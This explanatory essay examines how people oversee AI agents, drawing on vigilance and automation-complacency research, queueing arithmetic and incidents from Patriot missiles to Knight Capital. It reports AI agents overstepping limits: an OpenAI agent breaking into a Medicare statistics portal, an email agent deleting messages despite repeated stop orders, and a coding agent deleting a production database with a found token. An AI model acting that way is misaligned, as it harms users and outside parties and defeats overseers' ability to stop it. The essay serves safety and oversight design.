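An agent may harm people outside the organisation that runs it, who cannot read its logs. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. The government heard about the breach in September.

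Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending for an internal test, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on June 19 it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then got into the Medicare portal.

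| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had a record of it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed the agency | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

More than half of the delay passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. The company found it by searching back through billions of agent runs for misbehaviour. The records had existed since June, but OpenAI could not act on them until someone read them. Faster notice would have required an alert in June, when the agent first tried to get data that was not public.

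OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, because it was reporting its own agent's conduct. Checking first is reasonable before accusing someone else. The portal held no individual patient data, and the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. But OpenAI could not have been sure of that in advance, and while it checked, the agency did not know that its portal was vulnerable.

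The email went to an address for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily inbox check. It described a "security vulnerability", though it also explained that the model had used the flaw to read internal program files and create a test file on the server. After a weekend, security staff began checking whether the flaw was real, and confirmed it on September 15. In the meantime, an executive had told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The agency might have responded faster if the email had begun with the break-in.

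Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. The email included OpenAI's assurance that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, so the agency had to start from the company's account of what its agent had done. OpenAI rightly offered to supply supporting evidence and brief the agency's security team, but it did so in a message to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, whom OpenAI could have contacted directly, learned of the breach nine days after the email.

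## How well people supervise systems they do not operate

An overseer is useful mainly for catching failures that the AI and any automatic checks have missed. The usual objection to relying on one is that such failures are rare, people are bad at noticing rare events, and people lose the skill to judge and repair work that a machine does for them. If so, an overseer becomes less able to help with failures as the system becomes more reliable.

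Not all failures are rare. An agent may misread a request several times a day, and its user simply corrects it. Serious and permanent harm is less common. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, a category that included sending a customer an email. The objection therefore matters most for failures that cause serious and permanent harm, which people most want an overseer to catch.

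### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more and more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why. He imitated the job with a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which observers had to report. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the early drop at about 10 percent. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

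An overseer whose detection rate fell by 10 percent over a watch, from 80 percent of failures to 72 percent, would still be a valuable check. The starting rate matters more, and Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

Psychologists disagree about what declines when people monitor for long periods. *Signal detection theory* separates an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from everything else, from their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they report a signal. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments. Some found that sensitivity fell, while others found only that the criterion became more cautious. The review also discusses a third possibility, that observers stop attending to the display for a while.

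An employer would need a different remedy depending on why overseers fail to report a problem. Those who have become reluctant to report may only need to know that nobody will blame them for pausing an agent unnecessarily. Those who can no longer tell good actions from bad ones need rest or a clearer display, and those who have looked away need an alarm.

People also miss more signals when the harmless events around them come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. If this carries over to AI agents, doubling an agent's speed would make its work harder to watch even if it made no more mistakes per action. People also miss more signals when signals are rare, so a fast and reliable agent is probably the hardest kind to supervise by watching.

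An agent's log is easier to monitor than Mackworth's clock in one respect, because the overseer can reread an entry, whereas the clock's double jump was over in a moment. It is harder in another, because a harmful command can look just like a harmless one, while a double jump needed no interpretation. The vigilance experiments are good evidence that attention drifts, but they can't be used to predict what share of harmful commands a particular overseer will miss.

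### Trusting a machine that usually works

Supervisors often have other work to do while they watch. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand. An automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any it missed.

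Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe one such experiment with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The system always corrected 14 of them for some participants and always corrected 9 for others. For the rest, it switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. People with the changing system were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while people with either constant system caught a far smaller share.

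Among people supervising the two constant systems, those who had to step in seven times every ten minutes were not significantly more attentive than those who had to step in twice. This counts against the idea that people miss failures simply because failures are rare. They seem to have become inattentive because the machine behaved the same way all the time, although both systems failed far more often than a commercial product would.

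In the 1993 experiments, the gap opened after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to monitor the gauges, the gap disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. People can evidently supervise a machine for half an hour if that is their only job, but they do it much worse when they have other work to do at the same time.

An overseer's inattention can cancel out a large improvement in the machine. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attentive person catches 80 percent of what the system misses and an inattentive person catches 30 percent. If the better system leaves 2 malfunctions to catch and the worse one leaves 7, an inattentive person overseeing the better system lets through 1.4 on average, the same as an attentive person overseeing the worse one.

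AI agents are often good at one task and poor at the next, but this variation may not keep their users alert in the way the changing system did. The participants could see a failure on a gauge, and the pointer moved back when they corrected it. An agent's user may never learn about an error they missed, so the agent can appear constantly reliable when it isn't.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian, so it did not predict her path correctly. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the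 impact.

The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one the autumn before the crash.

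The Tempe crash resembles the complacency experiments more than Mackworth's. The operator had a competing activity, though a self-chosen one, and was supervising a machine that had usually managed without help. The operator did not miss a faint signal after a long watch. The crash is not evidence of skill loss, because any ordinary driver who was watching could have braked.

The case also shows that some overseers can do little except watch. The operator had a few seconds to act and no useful warning. Someone supervising a coding agent often has minutes or hours, and can sometimes undo the damage. Tempe is therefore a better guide to supervising vehicles and weapons than to supervising software agents, except when an agent does something irreversible.

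### Skill and situation awareness

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of how supervision erodes skill. It deals mostly with industrial plants. When an experienced operator changes a setting by hand, the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automatic system may have become a beginner again. That person takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the work needs more skill than usual.

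Bainbridge also distinguishes long-term knowledge of a process from knowing its current state. The second is part of *situation awareness*, the overseer's understanding of what a system is doing, why, and what will happen next. This understanding takes time to build, so operators who controlled plants by hand arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who must suddenly take over from a machine has no such preparation.

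In 1995 the human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people choose navigation routes with varying amounts of help from an expert system, an early type of AI program, which then failed. Those who had relied on it most understood their situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves afterwards, probably because they had become passive recipients of information. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, explored intermediate levels of automation that keep the operator involved.

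In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled the results of 18 experiments. Greater automation improved routine performance, but it reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once a machine selected actions rather than only analysing information. An AI in the loop selects actions, so the experiments give a reason to expect the same problems in people who supervise one.

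Experiments in which participants had to take over immediately may overstate how poorly people supervise AI agents. A developer whose agent has broken something can usually stop it, spend an hour reading, and ask another agent to make the repair. The developer needs less skill at doing the work quickly, but still needs to be able to tell whether the repair is right.

Bainbridge noticed that the first people to monitor automated plants had learned the work by hand, and doubted that later generations would have the same skills. Developers may be in a similar position, since most experienced developers today learned to program without an agent. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A study of how well today's experienced developers supervise an agent could therefore overestimate how well their successors will.

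Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. They add that users have to pursue their own goals while checking the agent's accuracy, judging the safety of each step and foreseeing its effects. Given the complacency experiments, doing several jobs at once may be a bigger problem than boredom.

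Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may reward the system for producing more of them, which would make careful oversight even harder. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this effect. A company could test for it by checking whether its agent's reports become easier to skim or less detailed as users become less attentive.

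Mitchell and colleagues dispute the argument that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as they unfold. The distinction is fair, but the evidence of harm to overseers is still thin, and much of it comes from developers' descriptions of their own work. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that they would be worse at supervising anything. The case for skill loss is strongest in industrial control, where people must perform practised actions. For AI agents, skill loss is plausible but largely unmeasured.

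### What users of coding agents do

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand than newcomers, but they interrupt the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newcomers. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate is nearly double that of newcomers, but they still leave about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted.

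The rise could have other causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. They may also hand over longer tasks. If users are equally likely to interrupt in any minute, turns about 1.8 times as long would account for the whole increase, even if users' attention did not change.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. In another 7 percent they already had enough help, and in a further 7 percent they wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same mix applied to experienced users, they would interrupt about 3 turns in 100 to correct Claude or give it missing context.

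The interruption rate doesn't measure whether users interrupted the right turns. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 turns go seriously wrong and its user interrupts 90 turns, the interruption rate is 9 percent whether the user stopped all 20 bad turns or none of them. To find the share of bad turns that users stop, someone has to review the uninterrupted turns and count how many should have been interrupted.

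Anthropic's method makes that difficult because Claude assigned the reasons for the interruptions, and privacy protections kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Anthropic (2026) noted the same problem in a project that let three outside research groups study its usage data with a similar tool. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Researchers could ask volunteers to share their sessions and have experienced developers review a random sample of uninterrupted turns.

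Other figures from the February study also have more than one explanation. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen because better agents need less correction, but they would also fall if staff were watching less. The success rate, which Claude also judged, would not reveal harm that staff had missed.

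On the public interface, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. If anything, both figures are too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Oversight therefore appears to be weakest on the work that is hardest to check. In Claude Code, however, the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so users can step in without first noticing a problem.

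Half of all Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. In early January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, so few users had to watch one source for a long time, as Mackworth's subjects did. Agents have since begun to work longer between interruptions, so these figures are less reassuring than they were. Software is also easier to supervise than most work because people can run and test the result. In law or medicine, where checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, people may move from approving to monitoring more slowly, or in a different way.

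### Oversight as an everyday job

The experiments lasted hours, but oversight can be part of someone's job for months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors over a three-month lecture period in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). The tutors reviewed anonymised chats between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The students had already read the assistant's answers, so the tutors were on the loop in the asynchronous mode.

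Each tutor had to review at least five chats a week, which comes to at least 480 chats between them over twelve weeks. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. If each interaction counts as one chat, the tutors had to read about a fifth of them.

The tutors found the work repetitive, compared it to a chore, and could not tell whether it had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it change what students saw, so the researchers used the feedback only once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors talked about the task less and less in their weekly meetings.

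In the same week, the researchers gave the tutors three new features, which let them choose which chats to review, share interesting chats with each other, and see comments on their feedback. Tutors most liked choosing and sharing chats. Seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher afterwards, and the eighth's rating did not change. The tutors still found the task repetitive and did not know whether their corrections mattered.

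The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed that they had called something a problem in one chat and acceptable in another. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can show reviewers where they disagree, but somebody in charge has to decide what the assistant ought to do. Without that decision, a reviewer's miss rate isn't well defined, because there is no agreement about what counts as a miss.

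The study covered only eight tutors on one course and did not measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught. But it adds a point missing from the vigilance and complacency experiments, that overseers need a reason to keep looking and are more likely to have one if their corrections visibly change the system.

Tutors who choose their own chats may leave the dull ones unread. The most interesting chats are not a random sample, so the errors in them are a poor measure of how often the assistant goes wrong. An organisation could assign part of the quota at random and let reviewers choose the rest.

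### How many agents one person can oversee

Kai Zhou at Nuro often has three or four agents running at once. How many more he could oversee depends partly on how often they need an answer and how long each answer takes. Suppose each agent sends two requests an hour at random times, and each request takes an overseer one minute on average. Twenty agents would then send 40 requests an hour, which would take up 67 percent of the overseer's time.

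The standard formula for the average wait in a queue with one server is *s* × ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load and *s* is the average number of minutes the overseer spends on each request. With 20 agents, the load is 0.67 and each request takes 1 minute, so a request waits an average of 1 × 0.67/0.33, or 2 minutes, before the overseer gets to it.

| Agents | Requests per hour | Load on the overseer | Average wait |
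|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 33% | 0.5 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 50 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 28 | 56 | 93% | 14 minutes |
| 29 | 58 | 97% | 29 minutes |
| 30 | 60 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 20 agents to 28 adds 40 percent to the overseer's work but makes requests wait seven times as long, because an overseer who is busy 93 percent of the time has little time to catch up after several requests arrive together.

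The formula assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however long the queue is, as they would if agents did other work while they waited. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, it sends no new requests in the meantime, and the average wait for 28 agents is only about 3 minutes. The queue then stays short, but the agents are idle while they wait.

The overseer can also shorten the queue by reading less carefully. With 28 agents, cutting the time per request from 60 seconds to 45 reduces the load to 70 percent and the wait from 14 minutes to less than 2. An overseer under pressure will be tempted to do this, and a manager who looks only at response times will see an improvement. But the overseer may need those 15 seconds to notice that a command is dangerous.

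One minute per request may be too low an estimate, because the overseer has to remember what each agent was doing. If switching between agents adds 30 seconds, 20 agents take up the whole hour. Bainbridge's operators needed 15 minutes or more to get a feel for a single plant, though they were preparing to run it, not to answer one question.

An overseer is also supposed to notice problems that no agent asks about, and the evidence on how well people watch many things at once is mixed. In a 1963 experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who monitored three displays did worse from the first signal onward. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, but they missed many signals throughout.

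Average load is a poor guide to delays when many agents run into the same problem at once. Suppose 20 agents normally send 40 requests an hour in total, and a shared problem doubles that to 80. The overseer can answer only 60, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After an hour, a new request waits about 20 minutes. Once the rate returns to normal, the overseer needs another hour to clear the backlog, so a one-hour burst causes two hours of delays.

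On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote human before going ahead. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests spiked. The backlog delayed some answers and contributed to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

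Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and it said afterwards that it would adapt them to its current scale. Hiring enough remote staff for a citywide power cut would leave most of them idle on ordinary days. Staff could instead answer once for many cars, for example with an instruction that applies to every dark signal in the affected area. They would then set a rule in advance rather than answer each request, and one wrong answer could affect every car at once.

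Overseers can also shorten waits by sharing a queue. If two overseers each looked after 20 agents, a request would wait 2 minutes on average. If they shared one queue for all 40 agents, the wait would fall to 0.8 minutes, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog. But each would then know less about any particular agent. Pooling therefore suits requests that a person can judge from the request alone, while an agent on a long and unusual task is better supervised by one person who has followed its work.

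### Rotation, practice and planted errors

The best-supported remedy for failing attention is to interrupt the watch. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline, while urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Employers should therefore change overseers' schedules before sending them reminders.

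Rotating overseers to limit fatigue works less well when they need detailed knowledge of what a system is doing. If two people swap every half hour and each needs 15 minutes to understand the situation, the person on duty lacks that knowledge for half of each turn. Overlapping shifts would avoid this but require more staff. People who review finished work can take breaks much more easily, because they can read later about anything that happened while they were away.

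Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she thought training should teach general problem-solving strategies. She observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. Companies that adopt a system to save labour will probably find that hard to accept.

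In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues had twenty-four people do three flight tasks at once, with a computer taking over one task for ten minutes at a time before handing it back. People steered and monitored better while the computer did another task, although the benefit faded with practice. Their performance did not suffer measurably when they returned to full manual control. Such short experiments cannot show whether a few hours a week without an AI agent would preserve a developer's judgement over several years.

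The third remedy is to plant known errors among an agent's actions and see whether the overseer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a rotation or more training. Their proposal is untested for AI agents, but vigilance research gives some reason to expect it to work. People notice signals better when signals are more common, and those who trained with frequent signals still do better after signals become rare.

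Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planted errors partly avoid this problem if overseers know to expect them and learn afterwards which errors were planted. Learning which were planted also gives overseers the feedback that helped Mackworth's observers. A planted action must be harmless even if the overseer approves it, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, where the dangerous command never ran.

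Planted errors would also measure an overseer's catch rate, which usage data cannot do, but a precise estimate takes a fair number of them. An overseer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. For one who catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 percent. An organisation could reach 100 sooner by pooling results across a team, which would also avoid turning the test into surveillance of individuals, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues raise.

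The results will overstate how well people catch errors if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. A command to delete the whole production database makes a poor test because an AI reviewer would probably block it before a person saw it. Better tests use errors that the AI reviewer tends to let through, such as a plausible deletion that goes slightly beyond what the user asked for. A company can collect these from its own incidents.

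## Stopping, overriding and correcting the AI

An overseer who catches an error still has to act on it in time, and the intervention itself can be a mistake. The table lists the main kinds of intervention, roughly in order of reach.

| Intervention | What the overseer does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Blocks one proposed action | The agent's plan, which it may pursue another way |
| Pause | Halts all further actions for a while | Whatever the agent has already done |
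| Take over | Halts the agent and does the work by hand | A task the person may not fully understand |
| Undo | Reverses something the agent has done | The cause, so the agent may do it again |
| Change the rules | Alters what the agent may do from then on | Past damage |
| Shut down | Ends the agent's work altogether | Past damage and unfinished tasks |

Refusing, pausing, taking over and shutting down can stop a harm. Undoing an action repairs the harm, and changing the rules prevents the next one. Suppose an agent is emailing a customer list to the wrong address. Shutting it down stops the emails, but somebody still has to contact the people who received the list, and the next session may repeat the mistake unless someone corrects the address.

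### The timing condition

An overseer can prevent a harm only if

*D* + *C* + *E* < *W*.

*D* is the time it takes to detect the problem, *C* the time it takes to choose a response, and *E* the time before the response takes effect. *W* is the intervention window, which starts at the first sign of trouble. A stop button that works within a second doesn't help if the person responsible for pressing it notices the problem an hour too late.

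Some harm builds up over time instead of happening all at once. If it builds up at a steady rate *k*, the total is about *k* × (*D* + *C* + *E*), so a late intervention still prevents some of it.

Two of the cases below involve older automation, not modern AI, but people supervised a fast machine in much the same way.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a mostly personal history by an Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the operator is on the loop.

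During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's radar showed the Tornado as a radar-seeking missile flying straight at the battery. The battery sent the signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

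The crew saw the symbol in time, and their missile worked. *C* failed because a minute was long enough to fire but too short to find out that the symbol was wrong. The crew had very little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they lacked one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. Their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have risked their own lives if the missile had been real.

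According to the Ministry, the crew launched the missile, which puts them in the loop, but Hawley attributes the loss to reliance on automatic mode. Either way, the Tornado's safety depended on someone doubting, within a minute, what the screen showed.

Commanders then kept automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned them to "ready". They apparently wanted to check again before each shot. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

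Here *D* failed, because the officer did not realise that his order had started an engagement he might need to stop. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley considers the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The other two of its eleven engagements mistakenly shot down coalition aircraft, though this was only about one in 20,000 of the 41,000 coalition flights. The Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft, and recommended more operator control.

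*Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of military accidents, traces the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. The British inquiry partly supports this view. The software's criteria covered radar-homing missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado matched them. Narrower criteria would probably have prevented the false alarm, whereas better training would have given the crew a reason to question it.

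### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The timeline comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator.

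| Time in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From July 27 | Knight installs new code but misses one of eight servers, which keeps an old, defective function |
| August 1, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts emailing staff about the error and sends 97 messages before the market opens |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server sends orders without counting how many have already gone through |
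| Next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause and remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which then fail too |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The orders stop |

By then the program had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million per minute of the failure.

The emails gave Knight 89 minutes to fix the fault before it did any damage. This was a failure of *D*, because nobody acted in that time. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

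After the market opened, the main failure was in *C*. Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up, but Knight had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to disconnect from the market. Its technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the orders kept going out. Disconnecting would have been the right way to stop the harm, whatever the cause.

A machine could have made that decision. The account in which the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, to about $6.65 billion. At that average rate, an automatic stop would have acted within about a second at the $2 million limit, and after about 40 seconds even at a limit of $100 million.

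### Two deletions by AI agents

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. The inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its history, replacing earlier parts of the conversation with a summary that left out her instruction. The agent then began deleting emails in bulk.

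Yue reacted quickly, according to the phone messages Willison reproduced. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop in capital letters. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer and kill the processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*.

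Yue noticed the problem and chose a response within about a minute, so *D* and *C* were short. *E* failed because her stop order was a message to the agent she was trying to stop. The agent may have disregarded her messages or not yet processed them, but either way she needed a control that did not depend on the agent.

Two months later, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent did this with a single call to the hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds (Tom's Hardware, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, 2026), which was too little time for an overseer to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent.

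In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token (a stored credential) on the user's machine and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway already delayed deletions for 48 hours when a person made them in its web dashboard, but it carried them out at once when a program, such as an AI agent, requested them. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request.

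TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that the agent later said it had guessed instead of verifying. This is weak evidence, because an AI's account of its own past behaviour may be wrong. Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems, which allowed one unconfirmed call to do so much damage.

### Buying time

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" on AI agents. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* quotes him as writing that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that the brake should not rely on the model to recognise its mistake, and that limits on an agent's access should operate outside the model.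 European law sets a similar requirement for high-risk systems.

Nadella's brake would have solved Yue's problem, but it would not have saved the PocketOS database. Knight's staff would still have needed to know when to use it. A brake shortens *E* but not *D* or *C*. It also has to cover everything the agent has started. Killing an agent on a laptop may not cancel a job it launched on a remote server, so a complete stop should also withdraw the agent's credentials.

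Delaying an action gives the overseer more time to stop it, but only if someone learns about the action before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, a 48-hour grace period will have ended 15 hours earlier. A delay should therefore come with an alert to someone on duty.

In a staged release, a change affects a small part of the system first, so that people can catch a fault before it spreads. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time, but this did not help because the old function did not run until the first relevant orders arrived. Sending a small share of those orders through the new code first would probably have exposed the faulty server at little cost, if someone had compared the orders going in with those coming out.

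Backups reduce the need to intervene quickly because people can repair the damage later. Crane complained that the PocketOS backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one deletion removed both. Railway also kept separate copies offsite. A backup offers little protection against an agent that can delete it with the same credentials as the original.

Limits on rate and size cap the damage an agent can do before people can respond. If Yue's agent had been limited to deleting ten emails a minute, it could have deleted about 30 between her first question and her last message. Limits also slow legitimate work, so they work best when set well above the agent's normal pace and far below what would be disastrous.

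### When the overseer is silent

An agent that proposes an action and gets no reply can proceed, wait, or drop the action. If it proceeds, it is treating silence as consent, which makes sense only if the overseer would have objected to a bad proposal in time.

Suppose a proposed action has an 80 percent chance of being good, with a benefit of 10, and a 20 percent chance of being bad, with a loss of 300. If the overseer doesn't veto it before the countdown ends, proceeding is worthwhile only if the chance that the action is bad has fallen below 10/310, or about 3 percent. For silence to lower it that far, the overseer would have to veto at least 87 percent of bad proposals in time. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer than 14 percent of dangerous commands, even though no command ran until they answered.

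Waiting is the better default when delay does little harm and the agent can work on something else. However, the situation can change between the agent's request and the approval. A developer who arrives at 9 a.m. and approves a deletion that the agent proposed at 2 a.m. may not know that a colleague has since saved new work in the same folder. Before acting, the agent should check whether anything relevant has changed and ask again if it has.

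Dropping the action suits unattended runs, where nobody will answer, and it keeps a late approval from triggering an action everyone has forgotten about.

Proceeding is the right default when inaction is the greater danger, as in a ballistic missile attack. After the F-18 loss, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific authorisation before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to get permission against ballistic missiles, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat, though luckily no more missiles came.

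The problem both before and after this change was using one default for every situation. Hawley mainly criticizes automatic mode for being mostly all or nothing. A better system would treat the operator's silence as permission to fire at a confirmed ballistic missile but not at something that might be an aircraft. Similarly, if nobody replies, a coding agent could go ahead with a test run but not with a deletion.

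### Stopping halfway

Pausing an agent can cause harm if the task is unsafe to leave unfinished. If an agent moves customer records by deleting each one and then writing it elsewhere, pausing it may leave some records deleted but not yet written. After Knight's orders stopped, the firm still held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost $460 million dealing with those positions.

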